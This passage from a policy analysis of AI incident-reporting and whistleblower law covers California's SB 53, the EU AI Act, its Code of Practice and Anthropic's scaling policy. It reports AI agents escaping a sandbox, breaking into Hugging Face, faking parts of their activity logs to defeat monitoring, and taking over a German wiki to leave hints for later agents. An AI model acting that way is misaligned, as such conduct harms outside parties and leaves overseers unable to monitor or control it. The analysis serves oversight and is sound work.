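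The act does not define when a company "discovers" something. If the invented company discovered the monitoring gap when the team lead received the two pages on the 9th, its report was due on the 24th, four days after the launch. If discovery required a senior manager to know, the 15-day reporting period would not have begun while the team lead stayed silent. A rule that started the period when any employee responsible for safety learned of an incident would prevent such silence from delaying the deadline.

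Large developers must also send OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is the only regular report to the state that does not depend on an incident. The evaluator's finding could have appeared in one of these summaries, since it concerned a coding agent that the company used internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the company tells OES in writing that it will follow another "reasonable schedule". The company writes the summary itself and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

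Both kinds of report go through an online portal. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, members of the public can use the portal too. OES must review incident reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

The law's first major test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, the OES deputy director for homeland security, said the incident had not met SB 53's threshold. The transcript, in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), also records him saying that what the state knew about the recent AI intrusions came from voluntary disclosure. When the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked whether the portal had received any reports,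 he described his office's work with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number.

In September, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, asked OES to explain. A spokesperson replied that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the law fairly but does not identify which part of the definition the attack failed to meet.

The known facts easily rule out three of the four kinds. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury. Nobody is known to have taken the weights of an OpenAI model. The attack was a cyberattack without human oversight, one of the events that can create a catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

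Whether the agents' behavior counts as deception under the law is harder to decide. The statute excludes deception only when it occurs in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published in July, described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reported from METR's findings that the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring.

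The attack could therefore have qualified if the deception also showed materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could argue that agents looking for test answers were nowhere near causing mass casualties. A regulator could reply that agents able to break into an outside company without their developer noticing might have done far more damage with a different goal. The regulator's argument is stronger because the clause concerns increased risk, not resulting harm. But the wording is vague enough that a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against reporting, and a penalty is unlikely when state officials agree with them.

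Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have produced. She also said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, pointed out that one of the models involved in Anthropic's intrusions into outside companies was not a frontier model, and asked whether the law's computing threshold should be lower. SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents involving non-frontier models.

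State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he was running for Congress at the time. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. Wiener's claim about audits is more persuasive than his claim about reporting, because an auditor might have found the agents' message board in OpenAI's records before July. SB 53 also once included independent audits, starting in 2030. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis (2025), legislators removed them to answer opponents' concerns, and also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

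A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the law was designed to adapt to new threats, but its built-in process for doing so is limited. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That list does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, the one that mattered in July. The legislature can still change that definition, and Snow said his office was reviewing the thresholds.

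### A stress test on ten incidents

Writing a good trigger is difficult outside California too, as the trial by Gomez and colleagues shows. They checked each of their ten cases against the eight criteria in order, asking which criterion would have triggered escalation and on what evidence. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change.

| Result | Cases |
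|---|---|
| Escalate: needs international coordination | State-sponsored cyber-espionage using an AI coding tool; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert: other countries should know or may need support | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
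| Discard: no international response | An alleged ricin plot; military use of AI to choose targets; the failed escalation of a credible warning |

The criteria worked best on a single, severe event with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage campaign. They worked less well on harm that builds up from many small events. No single deepfake met the severity test, for example, so the researchers assessed them as a group. Even then, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the required level in any single category on the researchers' numerical scale. The "escalate" result for these two cases therefore depends partly on judgement.

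The most relevant case here is OpenAI's decision not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account. The first criterion is whether AI helped to cause the incident, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT was only a place where someone might have detected the danger. That conclusion is defensible for a system meant to track harm caused by AI, but it means a company could ignore a serious warning, with fatal results, and the failure would never count as an AI incident. SB 53's list has the same gap. To cover suppression, a law needs a separate trigger for withholding a report, whatever caused the danger it described.

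In the exercise, the researchers tested their own criteria rather than SB 53, and they chose the cases and judged the results themselves. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often any set of criteria would fail. The researchers' criticisms of SB 53 come from reading its text, and the espionage case supports them. According to Guru's evidence to the Assembly, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model against 30 organisations, and the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. This attack meets the researchers' criteria for immediate escalation, but it would probably not be reportable under SB 53, because people directed it and its known harm was far below the threshold.

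The Hugging Face attack happened after the paper's April 2026 cut-off date, but it seems to meet the criterion for immediate escalation, which includes loss of developer control even without confirmed harm. California could adopt that trigger by deleting the words "causing death or bodily injury" from its own rule on loss of control. It would then need to define the term carefully, or any agent that briefly ignored an instruction might count as a loss of control.

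For moderate harm, Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on computer failures in finance. Its thresholds include whether an incident affects more than 10% of a firm's users, lasts over 24 hours or costs more than €100,000. A company can usually check such figures within days, but it may take months to estimate whether an event could have caused $1 billion in damage.

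### Who is protected for reporting what

SB 53 does not require any employee to report a danger, and a company that knows of a catastrophic risk does not have to send OES a special notice unless an incident has occurred. The law relies instead on employees to report voluntarily, and it protects some of them more than others.

| Person | Warning of a danger from catastrophic risk | Report of a breach of SB 53 |
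|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Other employee | Not protected by SB 53 | Protected under general California law |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI notes that a court could read this to include everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team. This uncertainty may deter people from reporting, since an engineer cannot know beforehand which reading will apply to her. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility. The protections exclude contractors, which matters because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A contractor can still report to the OES portal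 as a member of the public, but SB 53 would not protect her from losing the contract.

A covered employee may take a warning to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She needs nobody's permission and does not have to try the internal channel first. This route does not extend to the press or the public. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no breach of the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services (OES) lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

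The hypothetical evaluator would almost certainly be a covered employee, but she would be protected against retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe that her finding revealed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That test is stricter than the good faith she needs to use the internal channel, and three bad runs in twenty might not meet it. Her case would be easier once her company had missed the deadline for reporting the deception to OES, because she could then report a breach of the law. But that deadline fell after the launch, so her protection would be weakest when her warning could do the most good.

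A company's own promises can fill part of this gap. If OpenAI's framework had promised a certain level of monitoring, the two employees who complained about monitoring could have reported a breach of SB 53, and the law would have protected them whether or not they were covered employees. Specific promises therefore give staff something to report, which also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

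An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees. These rules are strong because most employers can find some plausible complaint about an employee's work, and the burden of proof makes such a complaint much less useful as a defence.

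The public penalties are far weaker. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for each failure to report an incident or publish a required document. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 about every eleven minutes and $1 million in under 18 hours. Neither fine would deter a company from breaking the law to protect a valuable launch. The difference still creates a bad incentive, because the fine for silencing the person who knows about an unreported incident can be a hundredth of the fine for not reporting it.

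Private lawsuits narrow the gap, because damages can exceed the fine. But they depend on an employee willing to spend years suing a former employer. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports that private parties cannot sue over SB 53's other requirements. Only the Attorney General can act against a company that hides an incident without retaliating against anyone.

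### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to censor it. An AI company could therefore argue that SB 53 unlawfully forces it to speak. Whether that argument would succeed depends on what the law requires the company to say and, to a lesser extent, on who will read it.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court let states require businesses to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much more suspicious of laws that make a company give opinions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court covering California held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled content such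 as hate speech.

Another decision of the same court suggests that making a report to the state confidential does not avoid the problem. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The assessments went to the state on request and were confidential. The court still treated them as compelled speech and found the requirement probably unconstitutional, largely because it made businesses judge content that others published.

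SB 53's incident reports are easier to defend because they state facts about an event, such as its date and what a model did, and do not require the company to judge anyone's lawful speech. Explaining why the incident qualifies, as the law requires, involves some judgement, but so does much routine reporting to safety regulators. The reports also inform the state of a danger without making the company deliver a message to the public. They are exempt from California's public records law, although officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. From 2027, OES must publish annual figures without identifying companies.

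The summaries of internal risk are more open to legal challenge because they contain predictions. However, they remain confidential, and SB 53 requires the company to send a summary of any assessment it has made, not to adopt the state's opinion. The requirement to publish documents is the most open to challenge. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments before launching a model, and it could argue that the state cannot make it speak on a subject as disputed as the size of those risks. California could reply that the company is describing tests of its own product and may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details. That reply is reasonable but less certain to succeed than the defence of incident reports.

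The ban on false statements does not compel a company to say anything, and its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should help it survive a free-speech challenge. The duty to show employees' disclosures to directors is probably the safest from such a challenge, since it concerns how a company handles its own information. If a court struck down the public summaries, the rest of SB 53 would remain in force because the act's provisions are severable. The free-speech objection is therefore a reason to prefer confidential escalation to compulsory publication, but it does little to weaken the case for escalation.

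### New York, Illinois and Congress

Two other states have followed California: New York with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois with SB 315. Snow told the California hearing that both laws were very similar to SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes all three laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

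The RAISE Act's most important difference from SB 53 is that it requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours. In the invented case, a company that learned of the monitoring gap on the 9th would have had to report it by the 12th, eight days before the launch, whereas California's limit ran until the 24th. The shorter limit gives a regulator a chance to ask questions while the company can still change its plans. But it will make little difference to an event like the Hugging Face attack if New York's officials interpret their reporting trigger as narrowly as California's have interpreted theirs, because the company would not have to report the event at all.

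New York's general whistleblower law also gives employees there broader protection than Californians have. LawAI explains that it covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. The danger can be to one person, whereas a Californian whose employer has broken no law needs to show a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property.

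California's rules also depend on Congress. In September 2026, as Mission Local noted, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act and a draft called the Great American AI Act. Any such law could displace some or all of SB 53, which gives way wherever federal law overrides it. A law that overrode state rules on testing and reporting AI models might leave California's employee protections in place, while a broader one could also remove the anonymous channel and the duty to inform directors. SB 53 itself overrides any city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

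SB 53 also lets OES approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A company can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and a breach of it becomes a breach of California law. This could give legal force to federal guidance that was otherwise voluntary. But the federal standard need not require any report to California, so OES could approve a system that left it uninformed.

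The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, deals only with retaliation. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and it would cover warnings about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without a minimum number of deaths. That would close the two largest gaps in California's protections. The bill would not require a company to pass a warning to its board or to the government, so a manager could still ignore an employee's report as long as she faced no retaliation for making it.

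California may act again before Congress does. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation. According to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. OpenAI, the industry's best-known company, opposed SB 1047 but has called for a stronger SB 53 since the Hugging Face attack. This change gives the legislature a good opportunity to require developers to report loss of control before anyone is hurt, and to require that urgent warnings reach directors within days.

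## The EU AI Act: a duty to report and its first test

California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to tell the state about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did tell the European Union (EU). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. The Act covers any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the attack.

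### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm that affects the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the risks that providers must address.

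A provider must test such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it from theft. It must also keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

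- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This list is wider than California's in that it covers harm regardless of how the AI caused it. A chatbot that contributed to one user's death could qualify without anyone stealing the model or losing control of it. But every item on the list requires that harm has actually occurred. The AI Act has no equivalent of SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers, so the evaluator's finding in the invented case would not qualify.

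### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Act does not define "undue delay" in days. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives specific deadlines. Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

| What the model's involvement led to | Time limit for the first report |
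|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The limit is shorter for a cyberattack than for a death, probably because an early warning can still help other targets protect themselves.

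The five-day category is the Code's most useful addition. A company that lost its model's weights to a foreign government would have to report the theft within five days, whereas California would require a report only if the theft caused an injury. As in California, the rules do not specify whose knowledge starts the time limit, so a team lead might delay the deadline by staying silent.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Act never mentions near misses but the Code mentions them three times. Companies must consider them when identifying risks. If near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the company must reassess its whole safety framework. Near misses can also be grounds for updating the company's report on that model. The evaluator's two pages might therefore reach the AI Office indirectly, in a revised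 document, although the company would not have to notify it of the event itself.

### What the Code says about boards and retaliation

Under the Code, each company should divide responsibility for systemic risk among named levels of the organisation. In the preferred arrangement, a committee of the board or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks. A senior executive who does not run research or product development monitors them, and someone else, such as the head of internal audit, gives the board assurance that this system works.

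In the invented company, this would have put at least one executive without a stake in the launch close to the evaluator's finding. But the Code does not name any findings that must reach the board committee or set a deadline for passing them on. The committee must oversee risk management in general but has no specific right to see the evaluator's report.

The Code covers retaliation under healthy risk culture. It lists several signs of one: staff know how to raise concerns, managers act on what staff report, and the company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year. Another sign is that the company does not dismiss, demote, sue or otherwise punish people for giving the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. These are examples of what a company might show the AI Office, so they are weaker than a ban.

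The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code, so Meta has the same duty to report as OpenAI. Signing affects how a company proves that it complies. Under Article 55(2), a signatory can rely on the Code until the EU adopts a formal standard, while other companies must show that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Missing a deadline in the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act, but a signatory that took a month to report a cyberattack would struggle to argue that it had reported without undue delay.

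### Whether a manager may block a report

An older law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, protects employees, and each member state has had to write it into national law. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act. Before then, someone who reported a breach had protection only if the breach also fell under a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

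The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and they can report a breach that hasn't happened yet if it is very likely to. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. An impartial person or department must handle the reports, acknowledging each one within seven days and explaining what the company has done about it within three more months. An employee may also report directly to a public authority. Going to the press is riskier, because the directive protects it only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure by the authorities to act.

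The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a model provider. They can write anonymously in any official EU language, and the Office can reply with encrypted questions without learning who they are. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) describes confidential channels for both employees and users. People who report to an EU body get the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

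The directive also comes close to banning suppression. Article 23 requires every member state to penalise people or companies that hinder or try to hinder a report, and it lists this separately from retaliation. Internal reports count. A head of research who ordered the evaluator not to use the company's channel could therefore break the law even if he never punished her. In France, the penalty for obstructing a report is up to a year in prison and a fine of €15,000.

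The team lead in the invented case would probably escape liability. He did not stop the evaluator from using the official channel. He received two pages from her, doubted them and told nobody. The directive does not clearly treat this as hindering a report, and no provision of the Act or the Code requires him to pass the pages on. If the evaluator had used the channel, the team lead could not have held her report back, but the person running the channel would not have had to show it to the board.

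The report must also concern a breach of the law; a danger alone is not enough. The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk is broad, which makes this requirement easier to meet. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring could have argued that the company was failing in that duty, without identifying a specific promise it had broken. The directive also covers information about attempts to conceal a breach. If a company was required to notify the AI Office and a manager hid the evidence, an employee could report the concealment as well.

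Geography is a bigger limitation. Many of the people who build frontier models work in California, and the directive operates through the national laws of EU countries. A researcher in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but if her American employer fired her, she would struggle to challenge the dismissal under European law.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI appears to have told the EU quickly. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before the public knew (Reuters, in The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on the 21st, so the Commission must have heard within about a day, before the Code's five-day limit ended on the 25th.

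The dispute over whether OpenAI owed this notice is mainly about Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the model on the market. OpenAI was testing new models when they escaped. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox does not fit that definition well.

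The Commission reads the Act more broadly. One of its officials said that it would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official believed had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which reported this explanation, notes that this reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites a different argument from unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

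The Act's text supports the second argument better than the first. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. One of the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act, also calls for a report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. Article 2(8) contains no provision that ends the exclusion when a model escapes. Neither argument is certain to succeed for a model that the company has never sold, because Article 55 mainly regulates models on the EU market. If the model is already on sale, the exclusion would help the company little.

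Even if the Act applied, the attack would have to count as a serious incident. Nobody died, and no critical infrastructure is known to have failed. But the agents copied private code and ran programs on someone else's servers, which could arguably count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of data protection rules if they reached personal data. The Code specifically mentions cyberattacks, so OpenAI, as a signatory, had good reason to report this one, but a voluntary code cannot widen the definition in the Act.

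### A second report, about a German wiki

OpenAI later reported an event that fitted the definition even less well. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems took over DseWiki, a German site for software developers. They stored results on it, left hints for later agents and sometimes tried to exploit its security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents.

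The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had OpenAI's report but refused to say when it had arrived. According to Hennis, Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew of the episode for weeks before saying anything publicly. If the episode was a serious cybersecurity breach and OpenAI waited that long to tell the AI Office too, it missed the Code's five-day limit by a wide margin. If it was not such a breach, OpenAI could lawfully have said nothing. The definition was too vague to settle the question, so the decision was again up to managers.

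Hennis suggests that the Code made reporting easier. The Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which gives a company one less reason to argue that a doubtful event falls below the threshold. OpenAI had also just said that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

The case also shows that the duty depends on the provider noticing an incident first, which The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls an obvious weakness. However, the Code suggests that companies watch public forums for signs of how people use their models, and such monitoring should find something like a wiki filling up with thousands of agents' notes.

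### What the Commission did next

The Commission's powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's first formal requests for information to 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said this set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she confirmed OpenAI and Anthropic had received questions.

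On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise it on the Act, to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays the further claim that the AI Office had found the companies' information insufficient. That claim concerned documents the companies had handed over voluntarily, so it does not show that OpenAI's original notice was defective.

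The word "investigation" also overstated what had happened by then. The requests that Virkkunen described publicly in October covered the same subjects as the August requests and had also gone to other companies. By her account, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents themselves only on Friday 6 November. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission's approach came in October, so there may have been an earlier round of questions that she did not mention.

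The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by December 2026. Bloomberg reported that month that the Commission planned to do so within weeks, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

The November questions covered how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They reveal more about the duty to report than the argument over the word "investigation" does, because a regulator receiving complete reports would already know most of the answers. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still had no overall picture.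 According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that her officials had learned of some cases from the press.

### Powers and fines

When the Commission requests information, it must give the legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself and bring in independent experts. It can then require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall is probably a greater threat than a fine in most cases, since it could stop sales across the EU.

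The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine a company for breaching Article 55, refusing to provide information, or giving misleading answers. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lets the company see the Commission's file and respond to its preliminary findings before any fine is imposed.

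These fines fall on companies, not on the managers who held back a report. The Commission must also discover a breach before it can impose one. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for anything it failed to do in July, when the duty to report already applied but the power to impose fines did not.

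### GovAI's proposals

In September 2026 GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, proposed seven changes to the reporting laws in Europe and the American states. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, not through the legal reporting systems.

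The first two proposals would extend the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. The second would largely end the argument over the research exclusion. Together, the two would have covered the forty-minute monitoring gap, the message board that OpenAI staff saw in late May and the attack itself. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents. To keep the number of reports manageable, a law would have to say which near misses count, for example those in which a model gets past a security boundary or disables its monitoring.

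Independent investigation is the proposal most relevant to suppression. OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood Research examined, and those dates left out the weeks when its staff saw warning signs. An investigator OpenAI did not choose could have asked the first team who it had told, and the executives why they rejected the two employees' warning. GovAI would reserve such investigations for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which is sensible because investigations are slow and expensive.

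An investigator also needs evidence, so GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must keep. The minimum would be records of what the agents did. If the list also included staff messages and drafts of internal reports, an investigator could see whether a manager had changed "severe" to "moderate". GovAI also proposes more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. The agents on the German wiki identified themselves as OpenAI's, but future agents may not identify their developer.

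Companies would also have to plan how to fix what went wrong, and regulators would check that they had made the fixes and make sure the rest of the industry heard the lessons. The last proposal is to test safe harbours, rules that shield a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly.

### Whether heavier duties discourage candour

The case for safe harbours became stronger in December. The two companies that now face formal proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic, had told the Commission about their incidents. Virkkunen has said that other companies had incidents too, and according to Punto Informatico she named Google DeepMind and Meta in her speech to the Scientific Panel. If the Commission acts only against the companies that told it most, executives elsewhere may decide it is safest to monitor their agents less closely and report less of what they find.

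The events of 2026 give this worry only limited support. OpenAI's report on the German wiki reached the Commission, though the Act may not have required it, and the Commission confirmed the report five weeks after the power to fine came into force. This suggests the threat of large fines did not stop the company from reporting. But outside researchers had investigated the wiki, so OpenAI may have had little left to hide. An incident that nobody outside the company could have found would be a better test, but such incidents are hard to study for the same reason.

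The Code says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not promise that the Commission won't use the report as evidence. Kolt and colleagues propose stronger protection, a legal shield against liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. They also suggest that companies joining a voluntary system could pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith, which would give them a financial reason to keep reporting.

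If reporting an incident gave a company broad protection from fines, a careless company could let its agents attack outsiders, report each attack promptly and never pay a penalty. A better rule would protect the company only from fines based on what a timely and honest report reveals, exclude reckless or repeated failures, and keep the full fine for late, false or missing reports. Victims should also remain free to sue. Near misses could have stronger protection than harmful incidents, since there are no victims to compensate and the main benefit of a report is what others learn from it.

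A safe harbour for the company would do little to change the team lead's incentives, because a delayed launch would hurt him just as much. The EU could instead start the time limit when any employee first reports the problem internally. A company that wanted the protection would then have a strong reason to stop its managers from delaying reports, because each day they waited would use up part of its remaining time.

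## Company safety policies and the White House accord: escalation by promise

Neither California's law nor the EU's would have required the team lead in the hypothetical case to pass on the evaluator's report, but their company could have promised to require it. Frontier developers publish promises of this kind in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since published their own.

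### Where a finding goes at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Under it, most findings about a model's dangers go into a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Specialists draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide whether to go ahead with developing or releasing the models. They must then promptly send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors.

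The directors must therefore hear about the risks, but usually only after the two executives have decided what to do. The exception is when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies are creating anyway. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report.

At Anthropic, the evaluator's finding might have waited months for the next Risk Report and reached the directors as a few lines in a long document. But a manager would have found it hard to remove the finding quietly, because at least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and some would probably notice if "severe" had become "moderate". Until July, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It then narrowed the group to protect sensitive information, and the rest now receive a lightly redacted version.

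An employee who believes Anthropic has broken the policy can report this more directly, and anonymously if she likes, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer. If her complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company must investigate promptly, document what it finds and protect her from retaliation. The board receives an update every quarter on all such reports, including those the company rejects. If the company finds that a report is correct and involves a material safety risk, it "will promptly notify the Board" and "may" tell the public.

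This is the strongest escalation promise in the policy, but it covers breaches of the policy, not dangers. The evaluator could use it if, for example, an earlier Risk Report had said that internal agents were monitored continuously, because Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with such descriptions or report the differences. If no document had mentioned monitoring, she would have no breach to report. The investigators also decide whether her complaint is correct and serious enough for prompt notice. If they wrongly reject it, the directors may not learn of it for three months. The directors are entitled to an update about her report, but not to its original text.

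Some employees won't know whether what they have seen is a breach. In early 2026, Anthropic (2026) expanded its separate policy on noncompliance and retaliation to let staff ask informally about possible violations. Non-disparagement agreements forbid people to criticise an employer, and the company also promises not to use them to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

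### Who decides that a threshold has been met

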